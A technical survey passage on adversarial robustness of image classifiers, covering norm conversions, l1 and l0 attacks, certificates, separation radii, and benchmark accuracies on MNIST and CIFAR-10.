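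An l1 limit bounds the total change to an input but not how that change is spread across coordinates. Against a linear classifier, the best l1 attack puts all of the change on the coordinate with the largest weight. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each coordinate to test how much image attacks depend on this concentration. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 of the pixel range or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. The median peak change fell by 80%.

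A linear calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 weights that look like Gaussian noise, and the l1 budget is 4, which Shirian and colleagues used for small images of that size. Pixel limits force the attack to change at least 4 coordinates. A cap of 32/255 on each coordinate forces it to change about 32, but the 32 largest weights are on average only about 17% smaller than the 4 largest. Adversarially trained networks varied more in their response to the cap.

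### The cost of converting from l2

When a result exists only for l2, one can convert it to another norm. For p ≥ 2, every vector v satisfies

‖v‖_p ≤ ‖v‖_2 ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖v‖_p

For p ≥ 2 in d dimensions, the lp ball of radius ε contains the l2 ball of radius ε and lies inside the l2 ball of radius d^(1/2 − 1/p)ε. Proving robustness at the larger l2 radius therefore guarantees robustness to any lp attack of size ε. For l-infinity, the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) is √d, or about 31.6 at d = 1,000.

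Whether the conversion loses anything depends on the signal. An l2 limit of 5 converts to an l-infinity limit of 5/31.6 = 0.158. This is exact for the evenly spread signal, but the true limit for the concentrated signal is 31.6 times higher. For the concentrated signal at ε = 0.1, the converted result guarantees that some classifier has a robust error of at most 3.3%, although the best classifier fails on only one input in two million.

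Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion to extend their theorem on vision transformers, but their preprint swaps the two norms in the inequality. The printed version fails for the vector (1, 1), whose l2 norm (1.41) is larger than its l-infinity norm (1). Their conclusion that an lp budget corresponds to an l2 budget at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large is still correct.

The conversion is very loose for the data in the paper's synthetic experiments. Each patch has 1,024 coordinates, and the class signal is a single value of ‖μ‖, in the first coordinate for one class and the second for the other. An l-infinity adversary can make the two signal patches identical only when ε reaches ‖μ‖/2. The l2 limit for these signals is 0.71‖μ‖, which converts to an l-infinity radius of 0.022‖μ‖. Even with the best possible constants, the converted theorem would cover less than a twentieth of the l-infinity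 radii at which robustness is possible.

### Linear classifiers trained under other norms

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove error bounds for adversarial training under any lp attack with finite p, and also discuss l-infinity. They use the signal-plus-noise model with a share β of wrong labels and many more dimensions than examples. Let q be the dual exponent, so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. After enough training steps, the robust error approaches at most

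β + exp(−C₁((‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖_q)/((C₂ + ε)√d) − κε)²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The factor κ is 1 for p ≤ 2 and d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2. The bound applies when the expression inside the square is positive.

The factor κ comes from bounding the dual norm of the weights by a multiple of their l2 norm. For l-infinity attacks, this bound is fairly tight when estimation noise dominates the weights, because the l1 norm of Gaussian-looking weights is about 80% of its maximum for a given l2 norm. The bound is much looser for l1 attacks. The dual norm is then the largest single weight, which for Gaussian-looking weights in 1,000 dimensions is only about 11% of their l2 norm, whereas the bound uses the full l2 norm.

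If the terms with ε in the fraction are small, the bound requires κε/‖μ‖ to be below a constant times ‖μ‖/√d. Here κε/‖μ‖ is the perturbation ratio after conversion to l2, and ‖μ‖/√d is the alignment of an averaging classifier trained on one example, when σ = 1 and d is much larger than ‖μ‖². The number of examples doesn't appear in this condition, so more data would improve the classifier but not this guarantee.

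Chen and colleagues say that for p > 2, low robust error requires a "slightly stronger" limit on ε than low clean error does. For l-infinity, their limit is ‖μ‖/d for robust error and ‖μ‖/√d for clean error, up to constants, a difference of a factor of √d. Their bound, however, allows ε up to about ‖μ‖²/d. At d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, this is about 6 times stricter than the clean limit, while their stated condition is 100 times stricter.

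The experiments used linear classifiers and 50 training examples, 10% of them with wrong labels. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, clean and robust errors fell steadily towards 10% as d grew. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, both errors eventually rose, as the theory predicts for signals weaker than d^0.25. The perturbation radii were 0.1 for l2 and 0.01 for l-infinity. At d = 200 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, the largest allowed perturbations have l2 norms of only 2% and 3% of ‖μ‖, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger ratios.

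As Wang and colleagues' objection implies, the bound on the training loss in the 2021 version is too weak to show a small robust training error. But Chen and colleagues also rely on a result of Li and colleagues, that the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin after the attack. If ε is strictly below the largest lp margin of the training set, the largest margin after the attack is positive, so the robust training error eventually reaches zero. The available convergence rate is only logarithmic in the number of steps, and a rough calculation gives a training time exponential in n. The objection therefore still applies for any realistic amount of training.

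The direction that gradient descent converges to has the largest attacked margin among weights of l2 length 1, which does not generally make it the most robust to l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity radius that a linear classifier withstands on its training data is its smallest score divided by the l1 norm of its weights, so the most robust classifier on that data maximises the margin per unit of l1 length. Adversarial training approaches this classifier only as ε rises towards the largest radius at which the training set is robustly separable. At small ε, its solution stays close to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, whose many small weights add up to a large l1 norm.

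The table estimates how much this matters on new inputs, for an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 100. The figures are calculated from the model, not taken from published experiments. The averaging classifier represents ordinary l2-based training, and the rule of Dan and colleagues uses the true noise level.

| Classifier | Robust error, signal in one coordinate | Robust error, signal spread evenly |
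|---|---|---|
| Best possible, μ known | about one in 2 million | 3.3% |
| Averaging | 0.26% | 7.1% |
| Rule of Dan and colleagues | about one in 200,000 | 10% |
| Averaging, ten largest weights only | about one in a million | 43% |

With the concentrated signal, the averaging classifier has 999 weights that contain only estimation noise, and the adversary can exploit all of them at once. The classifier's accuracy falls to chance at ε = 0.30, whereas a perfectly aligned classifier would stay above chance until ε = 5. Dan and colleagues' rule shrinks each weight by ε, which removes most of this noise. When the signal is spread evenly, the same shrinking also removes some of the signal, and with 100 examples this loss outweighs the benefit. Their optimality result is for large n, so it does not rule this out.

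Keeping only the largest weights works well if the signal is concentrated and very badly otherwise. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* reports a similar experiment with an l2 attack that can move only a limited distance along the signal. The classifiers were linear support vector machines trained on 4,000 examples in 361 dimensions. Setting all but the ten largest weights to zero brought the error close to the optimum for a concentrated signal, but not for an evenly spread one. A rotation turns one dataset into the other, so the failure comes from wrongly assuming sparsity, not from the l2 attack.

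### Generalisation bounds and certificates

The same mismatch of norms appears in results that make no Gaussian assumption. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, and it bounds the gap between training and test performance. Yin and colleagues (2019) and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) studied such bounds for robust learning.

The effect of an attack on a linear classifier takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the weights have l2 norm at most W.

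1. Without an attack, the complexity is at most W times the root-mean-square input norm, divided by √n.
2. An attack of size ε subtracts ε‖w‖* from the score of every example. Because this amount is the same for every example, it adds at most ε/(2√n) times the largest value that ‖w‖* can take.
3. For an l2 attack, that largest value is W. For an l-infinity attack, it is √d·W, because the dual norm is then the l1 norm.

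If the l2 norm of the weights is limited, an l2 attack adds a term to the bound that does not depend on the dimension d. Under an l-infinity attack, the extra term grows as √d unless the l1 norm of the weights is limited instead. The relative increase in the bound is smaller than √d suggests, because the inputs themselves usually have length about σ√d. With d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, an l-infinity attack of 0.1 raises the bound by about 5%, and an l2 attack of 0.5 raises it by under 1%.

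Randomised smoothing is a way to certify individual predictions. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the input many times and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two labels and the more common one appears with probability p. No perturbation of l2 length below

sΦ⁻¹(p)

can then change the answer. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all regions with probability p under the noise, a half-space facing away from the shift loses the most probability, and a shift of length α reduces it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − α/s). The answer is safe while this exceeds one half.

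The l2 radius does not depend on the dimension, but converting it to l-infinity divides it by the square root of the dimension. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certificate is 1.16 in l2. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so the l-infinity certificate is 1.16/55.4 = 0.021, or about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. A classifier that depends on only one coordinate withstands an l-infinity change of 1.16. However, p does not show which coordinates matter, so a certificate based on p alone must hold for the worst direction.

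### Attacks on a few coordinates

An l0 adversary may change up to k coordinates by any amount. The set of allowed changes isn't convex, so the rule for the remaining signal no longer applies. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) analyse this case in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*.

A single change defeats any linear classifier, because a large enough change to one coordinate with non-zero weight reverses the sign of the score. Delgosha and colleagues give the resulting robust error as 50%, but by their own definition it is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input achieves 50%. A single change also removes all the information in a signal confined to one coordinate, which is the signal that withstands the largest perturbations under l-infinity.

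When the signal is spread out, a classifier can withstand many changed coordinates, but only if it is nonlinear. If the adversary can change k coordinates, one such classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. This removes the extreme values the adversary introduces. For an evenly spread signal with ‖μ‖ = σ, as d grows, the attack provably has almost no effect if k is well below √(d/log d), and no classifier does better than chance if k is above √d·log d.

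The attack behind the second result removes the signal one coordinate at a time. Suppose the label is +1 and a coordinate has a positive mean.

1. If the observed value is negative, the adversary leaves it alone, because it already favours the wrong label.
2. If the value is positive, the adversary keeps it with a probability equal to its density under the label −1 divided by its density under +1. Otherwise the adversary replaces it with a random number.
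3. For the label −1, the adversary does the mirror image. The coordinate then has the same distribution under both labels.

An adversary seldom needs to change a coordinate with a weak signal. With d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, if the signal is spread evenly over all coordinates, each needs changing about 13% of the time, so removing all information about the label takes about 126 changes on average. If the same signal is spread evenly over only 100 coordinates, it takes about 38.

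The published error bound for the trimming classifier is vacuous at d = 1,000, even for one change, but one can estimate the error directly. The best attack replaces the k largest products with very low values. The classifier then drops those values and the k largest remaining products, so it loses the 2k largest original products. For the evenly spread signal, this gives a robust error of about 0.03% for 10 changes and 1.6% for 20.

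A coordinate with an unusually strong signal can make a classifier less robust. Delgosha and colleagues consider a signal with one coordinate of size d^(−1/3) and the rest of order d^(−1/2). A trimming classifier that uses every coordinate is provably safe only against slightly fewer than d^(1/3) changes. Ignoring the strongest coordinate raises this limit to nearly d^(1/2). The clean error hardly increases, because that coordinate's share of the signal vanishes as d grows.

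Zhang and colleagues remark that changing even one coordinate can cause a large robust error in their patch model. They infer this from their l2 result, because one unlimited change can be longer than ‖μ‖. The conclusion is right for the signals in their experiments, where a single change per patch makes both signal patches identical, but it doesn't hold for every signal. If the two signals are evenly spread vectors that differ in 512 of their 1,024 coordinates, a classifier that chooses the nearer one by counting matching coordinates withstands 255 changes to the signal patch. The inference fails because an l2 ball contains perturbations in every direction, while changing one coordinate perturbs the input only along that coordinate.

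### Arbitrary perturbation sets

The rule for the remaining signal extends to asymmetric perturbation sets. Suppose an adversary can only darken pixels, by up to 0.2 each. A classifier designed for this attack can shift its boundary to offset a darkening of 0.1, the midpoint of the range, which leaves a symmetric attack of up to 0.1 in either direction. In general, if the set K of allowed perturbations is closed, bounded and convex, the lowest robust error is the same as for the symmetric set of all vectors (u − v)/2 with u and v in K.

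Convexity matters much more. A linear score has the same lowest value over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. A linear classifier is therefore no more robust to the original set than to the hull. If an attacker can change any one coordinate by any amount, the hull is the whole space. Chen and colleagues mention 2020 work by Montasser and others on which perturbation sets let a learner find a robust half-space when some labels are randomly wrong.

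For a perturbation set that isn't convex, moving both class means by one fixed vector still gives a valid lower bound on robust error, but the bound can be far too low. With the evenly spread signal and 20 changes, a fixed shift can remove the signal from 20 of the 1,000 coordinates, which gives a lower bound of about one in 2.7 million. A linear classifier fails on every input, and the trimming classifier fails on about 1.6%. The fixed shift is a weak attack here because it always changes the same 20 coordinates, while an l0 adversary can choose different ones for each input.

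## Measuring the ratio on real images

The perturbation ratio depends on the signal norm ‖μ‖, which is not given for real images. Judging whether a radius is large for a set of photographs therefore requires estimating the signal from the photographs. There are three natural substitutes for ‖μ‖, and they can differ by a large factor on the same data.

### Three substitutes for the signal norm

In the two-class model, ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the class means. The most literal substitute for real images is therefore half the distance between the average images of two classes. On any data, this value is an upper bound on the perturbation length that a linear classifier can withstand on every image. If a linear classifier withstands every perturbation of length α on every image, its score divided by ‖w‖ averages at least α on one class and at most −α on the other. These averages are the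 normalized scores of the two class means, so the means must be at least 2α apart.

This limit does not apply to non-linear classifiers. If a dataset of white digits on a black background also includes the photographic negative of each image, the average image of every class is uniform grey, so the distance between class means is zero. But a classifier that first checks the background colour should be about as robust as one for the original digits.

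Half the distance to the nearest image of another class avoids this problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct under every perturbation shorter than r. This classifier chooses the class with the nearest possible image. It is correct because the perturbed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. If r is exactly half the distance between the two closest images of different classes, perturbations longer than r can turn both into the same input, so no classifier can be robust on both. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses this r, the separation radius, as the test radius for corrupted inputs because it depends only on the dataset and not on a judgement about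 which changes people notice.

The third substitute comes from the optimal-transport bound, which pairs images of different classes that lie within 2α of each other. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for classes 3 and 7 of several datasets (the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, cats and horses in CIFAR-10), with 2,000 training images per class. When α reaches the separation radius of those images, the first close pair forces one error among the 4,000 images, or 0.025%. Both substitutes therefore give the same radius for the first error, but the transport bound also shows how quickly errors accumulate as α increases further.

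For Gaussian classes, the bound reaches one half exactly at α = ‖μ‖, so the radius at which it reaches one half is the closest equivalent of the signal norm for classes of any shape. Bhagoji and colleagues report that this l2 radius is much larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

The table gives published distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first two rows are half the smallest distances that Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert found in subsets of 10,000 images in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). The third row is half the smallest distances that Yang and colleagues found by searching the full training sets. The last row is from Bhagoji and colleagues.

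| Measurement | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation radius, 10,000 images | l2 | 1.52 | 1.81 |
| Separation radius, 10,000 images | l-infinity | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Separation radius, full training set | l-infinity | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Radius above which adversarial training failed, classes 3 and 7 | l2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

CIFAR-10 looks slightly easier than MNIST by l2 separation, but adversarial training failed on it at a much smaller radius. Training failed even below the separation radius, where a classifier that is robust on every training image probably exists. (The first row covers all ten classes, and two particular classes are usually further apart than the closest pair among ten.) Bhagoji and colleagues think training fails because many perturbed images end up close to the boundary.

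### Why separation overstates robustness

The smallest distance in a dataset depends on how many images it contains. For both datasets, the l-infinity separation radius was about a fifth smaller on the full training set than on the 10,000-image subset. A single image can also change the smallest distance. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, contains one picture twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 images to get a meaningful measurement.

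A finite sample from the Gaussian model can make robust classification look possible at radii where it is not. With d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 inputs drawn from each class, a rough calculation puts the closest two inputs of different classes about 40 apart, so the separation radius is about 20. Yet no classifier can beat chance on new inputs at any radius above 5. The noise keeps the sampled points apart, just as it enlarges the training margin, and a transport bound computed from the same sample would also be zero up to a radius of about 20.

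Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the full distribution, while they measured only particular images. To check that ordinary network designs can represent a robust classifier, they trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 99.99% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of radius 0.031. This result shows that a network can fit these images robustly, but not that it could learn to do so from the training set.

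At the attack radii that Yang and colleagues list as typical, the ratio of attack radius to separation radius is 0.27 on MNIST, 0.29 on CIFAR-10, 0.66 on SVHN and 0.06 on a subset of ImageNet. They conclude that nothing in these datasets forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This holds for the images they measured, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off on new ones.

### A radius of 0.5 can be large or small

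An l2 radius is hard to interpret without the image size. When each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, as in the digits that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged, every l2 distance doubles, so a fixed radius α is half as large relative to the signal. L-infinity distances stay the same, and l1 distances quadruple.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained networks at l2 radii up to 3 on ImageNet, but stopped at 1 on CIFAR-10 because its images have a lower resolution. ImageNet networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, a radius of 3 on ImageNet would correspond to 3/7, or about 0.43, on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the usual 0.5.

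This conversion is approximate because real high-resolution images contain new detail as well as repeated pixels. Risse and colleagues measured a smallest l2 distance of 5.24 for Tiny ImageNet, at 64 pixels wide, and 3.61 for CIFAR-10, at 32 pixels wide, which is a factor of 1.45 instead of 2. The two datasets also differ in content, number of images and number of classes, and more images or classes make a close pair more likely.

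*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) concludes that, for almost all images in certain classes, the distance to the nearest image outside the class becomes vanishingly small relative to the typical distance between two images as image size grows. The typical distance is between images drawn uniformly at random, which look like static. It grows with every pixel added, much as the input norm does in the Gaussian model, so it doesn't measure the signal, and enlarging a photograph doesn't bring its class closer to the others.

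Rescaling pixel values has a similar effect to changing the resolution. Many programs subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation before an image enters the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every distance becomes four times as large. A perturbation of length 0.5 after this step has length 0.125 in the original pixel values.

Even at the same resolution and scale, a radius can be small for one dataset and too large to avoid errors on another. German Traffic Signs and CIFAR-10 both contain 32 × 32 colour images. The closest traffic sign images from different classes are only 0.90 apart in l2, so the dataset's separation radius is 0.45. A radius of 0.5 is 28% of the separation radius on CIFAR-10 but 111% on German Traffic Signs, where it forces errors.

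The choice of norm adds another ambiguity. An l-infinity radius of 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10, allows a change of that size in each of 3,072 values. The total l2 length can reach

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

The longest perturbation in the l-infinity ball has an l2 length 3.5 times the usual l2 radius of 0.5 and close to the l2 separation radius of 1.81. But the l-infinity ball doesn't contain the l2 ball, because an l2 attack of length 0.5 can change one pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times the l-infinity limit.

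Risse and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the lp norm only stretches the curve of robust error against radius, so radii convert exactly between norms. The stretch factor from l-infinity to l2 is the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm. If the weights look like Gaussian noise, an l-infinity radius of 8/255 causes the same robust error as an l2 radius of about 1.39. If they are spread evenly over fewer than 254 of the 3,072 input values, an l2 attack of radius 0.5 is stronger than the l-infinity attack. Because the factor depends on the classifier, the ranking of two classifiers by robust error can change with the norm.

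### Benchmark accuracy under the two norms

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. The networks date from 2018 to 2024. The table gives average CIFAR-10 accuracies on two of the leaderboard's tracks.

| Test radius | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy, ten most robust |
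|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 93.8% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.7% |

The most robust network on the l-infinity track has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on clean images. On average, robust networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 3.5 percentage points on the l2 track and 7.6 on the l-infinity track. About half of the comparisons across the whole benchmark use a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one.

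Bunzel attributes the smaller loss on the l2 track to a weaker attack. But the ratio of attack radius to separation radius, calculated with the distances of Risse and colleagues, is 0.28 for the l2 track and 0.23 for the l-infinity track, so the l2 attack should have been slightly harder to withstand. The tracks contain different networks, some of which had extra training data, so the gap of 23 points isn't a clean measure of the difference between the norms. Still, a gap this large makes it doubtful that separation ratios are comparable across norms.

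### How accuracy changes with the radius

Klabunde and colleagues trained the same network designs at several l2 radii on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 94.2% / 1.0% | 91.9% / 29.1% | 88.3% / 44.0% | 83.6% / 48.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% / 0.2% | 86.1% / 25.5% | 78.7% / 37.7% | 71.3% / 45.6% |
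| VGG-16 | 91.2% / 0.02% | 87.9% / 22.7% | 82.4% / 37.7% | 70.2% / 46.6% |

The clean accuracies can be compared along each row, and they fall steadily as the training radius grows. The accuracies under attack are harder to interpret because Klabunde and colleagues give a test radius, 0.25, only for the ordinarily trained networks and don't name the test attack.

Judging from the numbers, the other three columns appear to share one test radius, larger than 0.25. If each network had instead been tested at its own training radius, the DenseNet trained at radius 1 would keep at least 48.2% accuracy at the easier radius of 0.25, where the network trained for that radius kept only 29.1%. Such a large gap in that direction is unlikely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, accuracy under attack falls as the training radius grows, from 78.3% at 0.25 to 54.2% at 3 for the same design, as expected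 if each network was tested at its own training radius. None of these figures is comparable with the 76.4% average on RobustBench, where the attack and the radius are known.

Results at one radius can also rank networks in the wrong order. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results at only one radius. They also tested five CIFAR-10 networks at three l-infinity radii. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the error at 8/255 predicted from the errors at the two smaller radii, using the formula for a linear classifier on Gaussian data.

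| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 | Predicted at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% | 93% |
| Certified bound as the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Larger margins, with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% | 85% |
| Larger margins in two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest among the four robust methods at 8/255. A paper that reported only one of these radii could have recommended or dismissed adversarial training, depending on the radius.

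The formula for the error at radius α is Φ((α − m)/s), where m is the classifier's average margin and s is the spread of its margins. We can find m and s from the measured errors at two radii, then use the formula to predict the error at any other radius. For these networks, the predictions are within about 1.3 percentage points of the measured errors, even though the networks are not linear and CIFAR-10 is not Gaussian. This is only mild support for the formula, because any smooth curve with two adjustable parameters might fit well over such a short range of radii.

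The formula would do worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. There, the error curves of some networks bend near the radius used in training. Risse and colleagues suspect that training moved the boundary just beyond that radius for many images, which lowers the reported error without making the network much more robust.

The same formula, applied to the RobustBench averages, estimates the ratio without using distances between images. A clean error of 8.2% implies an average margin of 1.39 times the spread, and a robust error of 23.6% implies that 0.72 times the spread remains after the attack. An l2 attack of radius 0.5 therefore removes about 48% of the average margin. On the l-infinity track, the attack removes 93%. These estimates are crude because there are ten classes and the averages mix many networks, but unlike the separation ratios, they rank the two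 attacks correctly. They measure the signal that trained networks use, which in the linear model corresponds to a‖μ‖ rather than ‖μ‖.

### Images whose true class changes inside the ball

All of these accuracies assume that the attack doesn't change the image's true class. On MNIST, this assumption fails at radii that researchers have tested. In the subset used by Risse and colleagues, the closest two digits of different classes are 3.03 apart in l2, the length of a change that turns about nine black pixels white. A ball of radius 3.03 around either digit contains the other, which is the problem Suggala and colleagues object to. Experiments have gone beyond this distance. Attacks of length 4 misled people in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and Bhagoji and colleagues could still train a network on the digits 3 and 7 at a radius of 3.8.

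Errors become unavoidable at half this distance, where the balls around the two images meet. Risse and colleagues seem to overlook the factor of two when they say that CIFAR-10 classifiers must trade accuracy against robustness from an l-infinity radius of about 0.25, which is roughly the full distance between the closest images. Their measurement of 0.27 for that distance implies a conflict from 0.135.

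The distance to the nearest image in a dataset also overstates how far an image can be changed without changing its true class. A dataset contains only a few of the images that people could draw. For example, closing the gap at the top of an open-topped 4 can turn it into a 9. If this takes turning four black pixels white, the change has l2 length 2, and the dataset may contain no image that looks like the result.

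For CIFAR-10, a perturbation at the usual l2 radius of 0.5 is less likely to change an image's class. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The closest two images of different classes differ by about 17 levels per value, which suggests that both are low-contrast photographs. Among the traffic signs, the closest such pair differs by only about 4 levels per value.

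### When the signal is not one vector

The most damaging direction is the same for every input in the Gaussian model, but it varies between images. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) defines the signal direction separately for each input, as the shortest path to the boundary of the best robust classifier. When the two classes lie on concentric spheres, this direction points straight towards or away from the centre. Half the distance between the class means is then zero because the means coincide, but a classifier can still be robust up to half the gap between the spheres.

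One experiment tested how much direction matters by limiting the attacker to a few random, mutually perpendicular directions, one at a time, at a fixed radius. With more directions, the attacker is more likely to find one close to the signal direction. The experiment compared ordinary adversarial training with a method that also produces certificates. As the number of directions grew, the certified method fell behind by up to 45 points of robust error on the spheres and 5 on CIFAR-10. Its clean error was up to 25 points higher on the spheres and 15 points higher on CIFAR-10.

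The CIFAR-10 attacks had an l2 length of 2.5, exceeding the separation radius of 1.81. A full l2 attack of that length would force errors, but an attack restricted to choosing one direction from a perpendicular set is much weaker. Even with all 3,072 directions available, the best one typically has a cosine of only about 0.065 with any given signal direction, so the attack moves the input about 0.16 along that signal direction. Dividing 2.5 by a distance between images would therefore give a meaningless ratio for this attacker.

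The ratio is a better predictor when the attacker can use the whole l2 ball. On the spheres, De Bartolomeis and colleagues raised the radius with the gap fixed, and in a separate test shrank the gap with the radius fixed at 4. Both changes raise the ratio of radius to gap, and both made the certified method fall further behind. The researchers could not repeat the second test on photographs, because nobody can move the CIFAR-10 classes closer together without changing anything else.

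*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered the MNIST handwritten digits, for instance by pushing pixel values towards black or white, and trained a robust network on each version. Versions with larger distances between classes tended to give higher robust accuracy. But three versions with the same distance, 7.12, and so the same ratio, gave 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%. The error rate was about six times as high on the worst of these versions as on the best.

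On real images, a separation ratio above 1 proves that some errors are unavoidable, but a ratio below 1 gives little information about the accuracy a trained network will reach. The ratio is most useful for comparing radii on one dataset in one norm. Risse and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of robust error against radius. Dividing the radius by the separation radius would put curves for the same pictures at different resolutions or pixel scales on one axis, if every group measured the separation on the same images.
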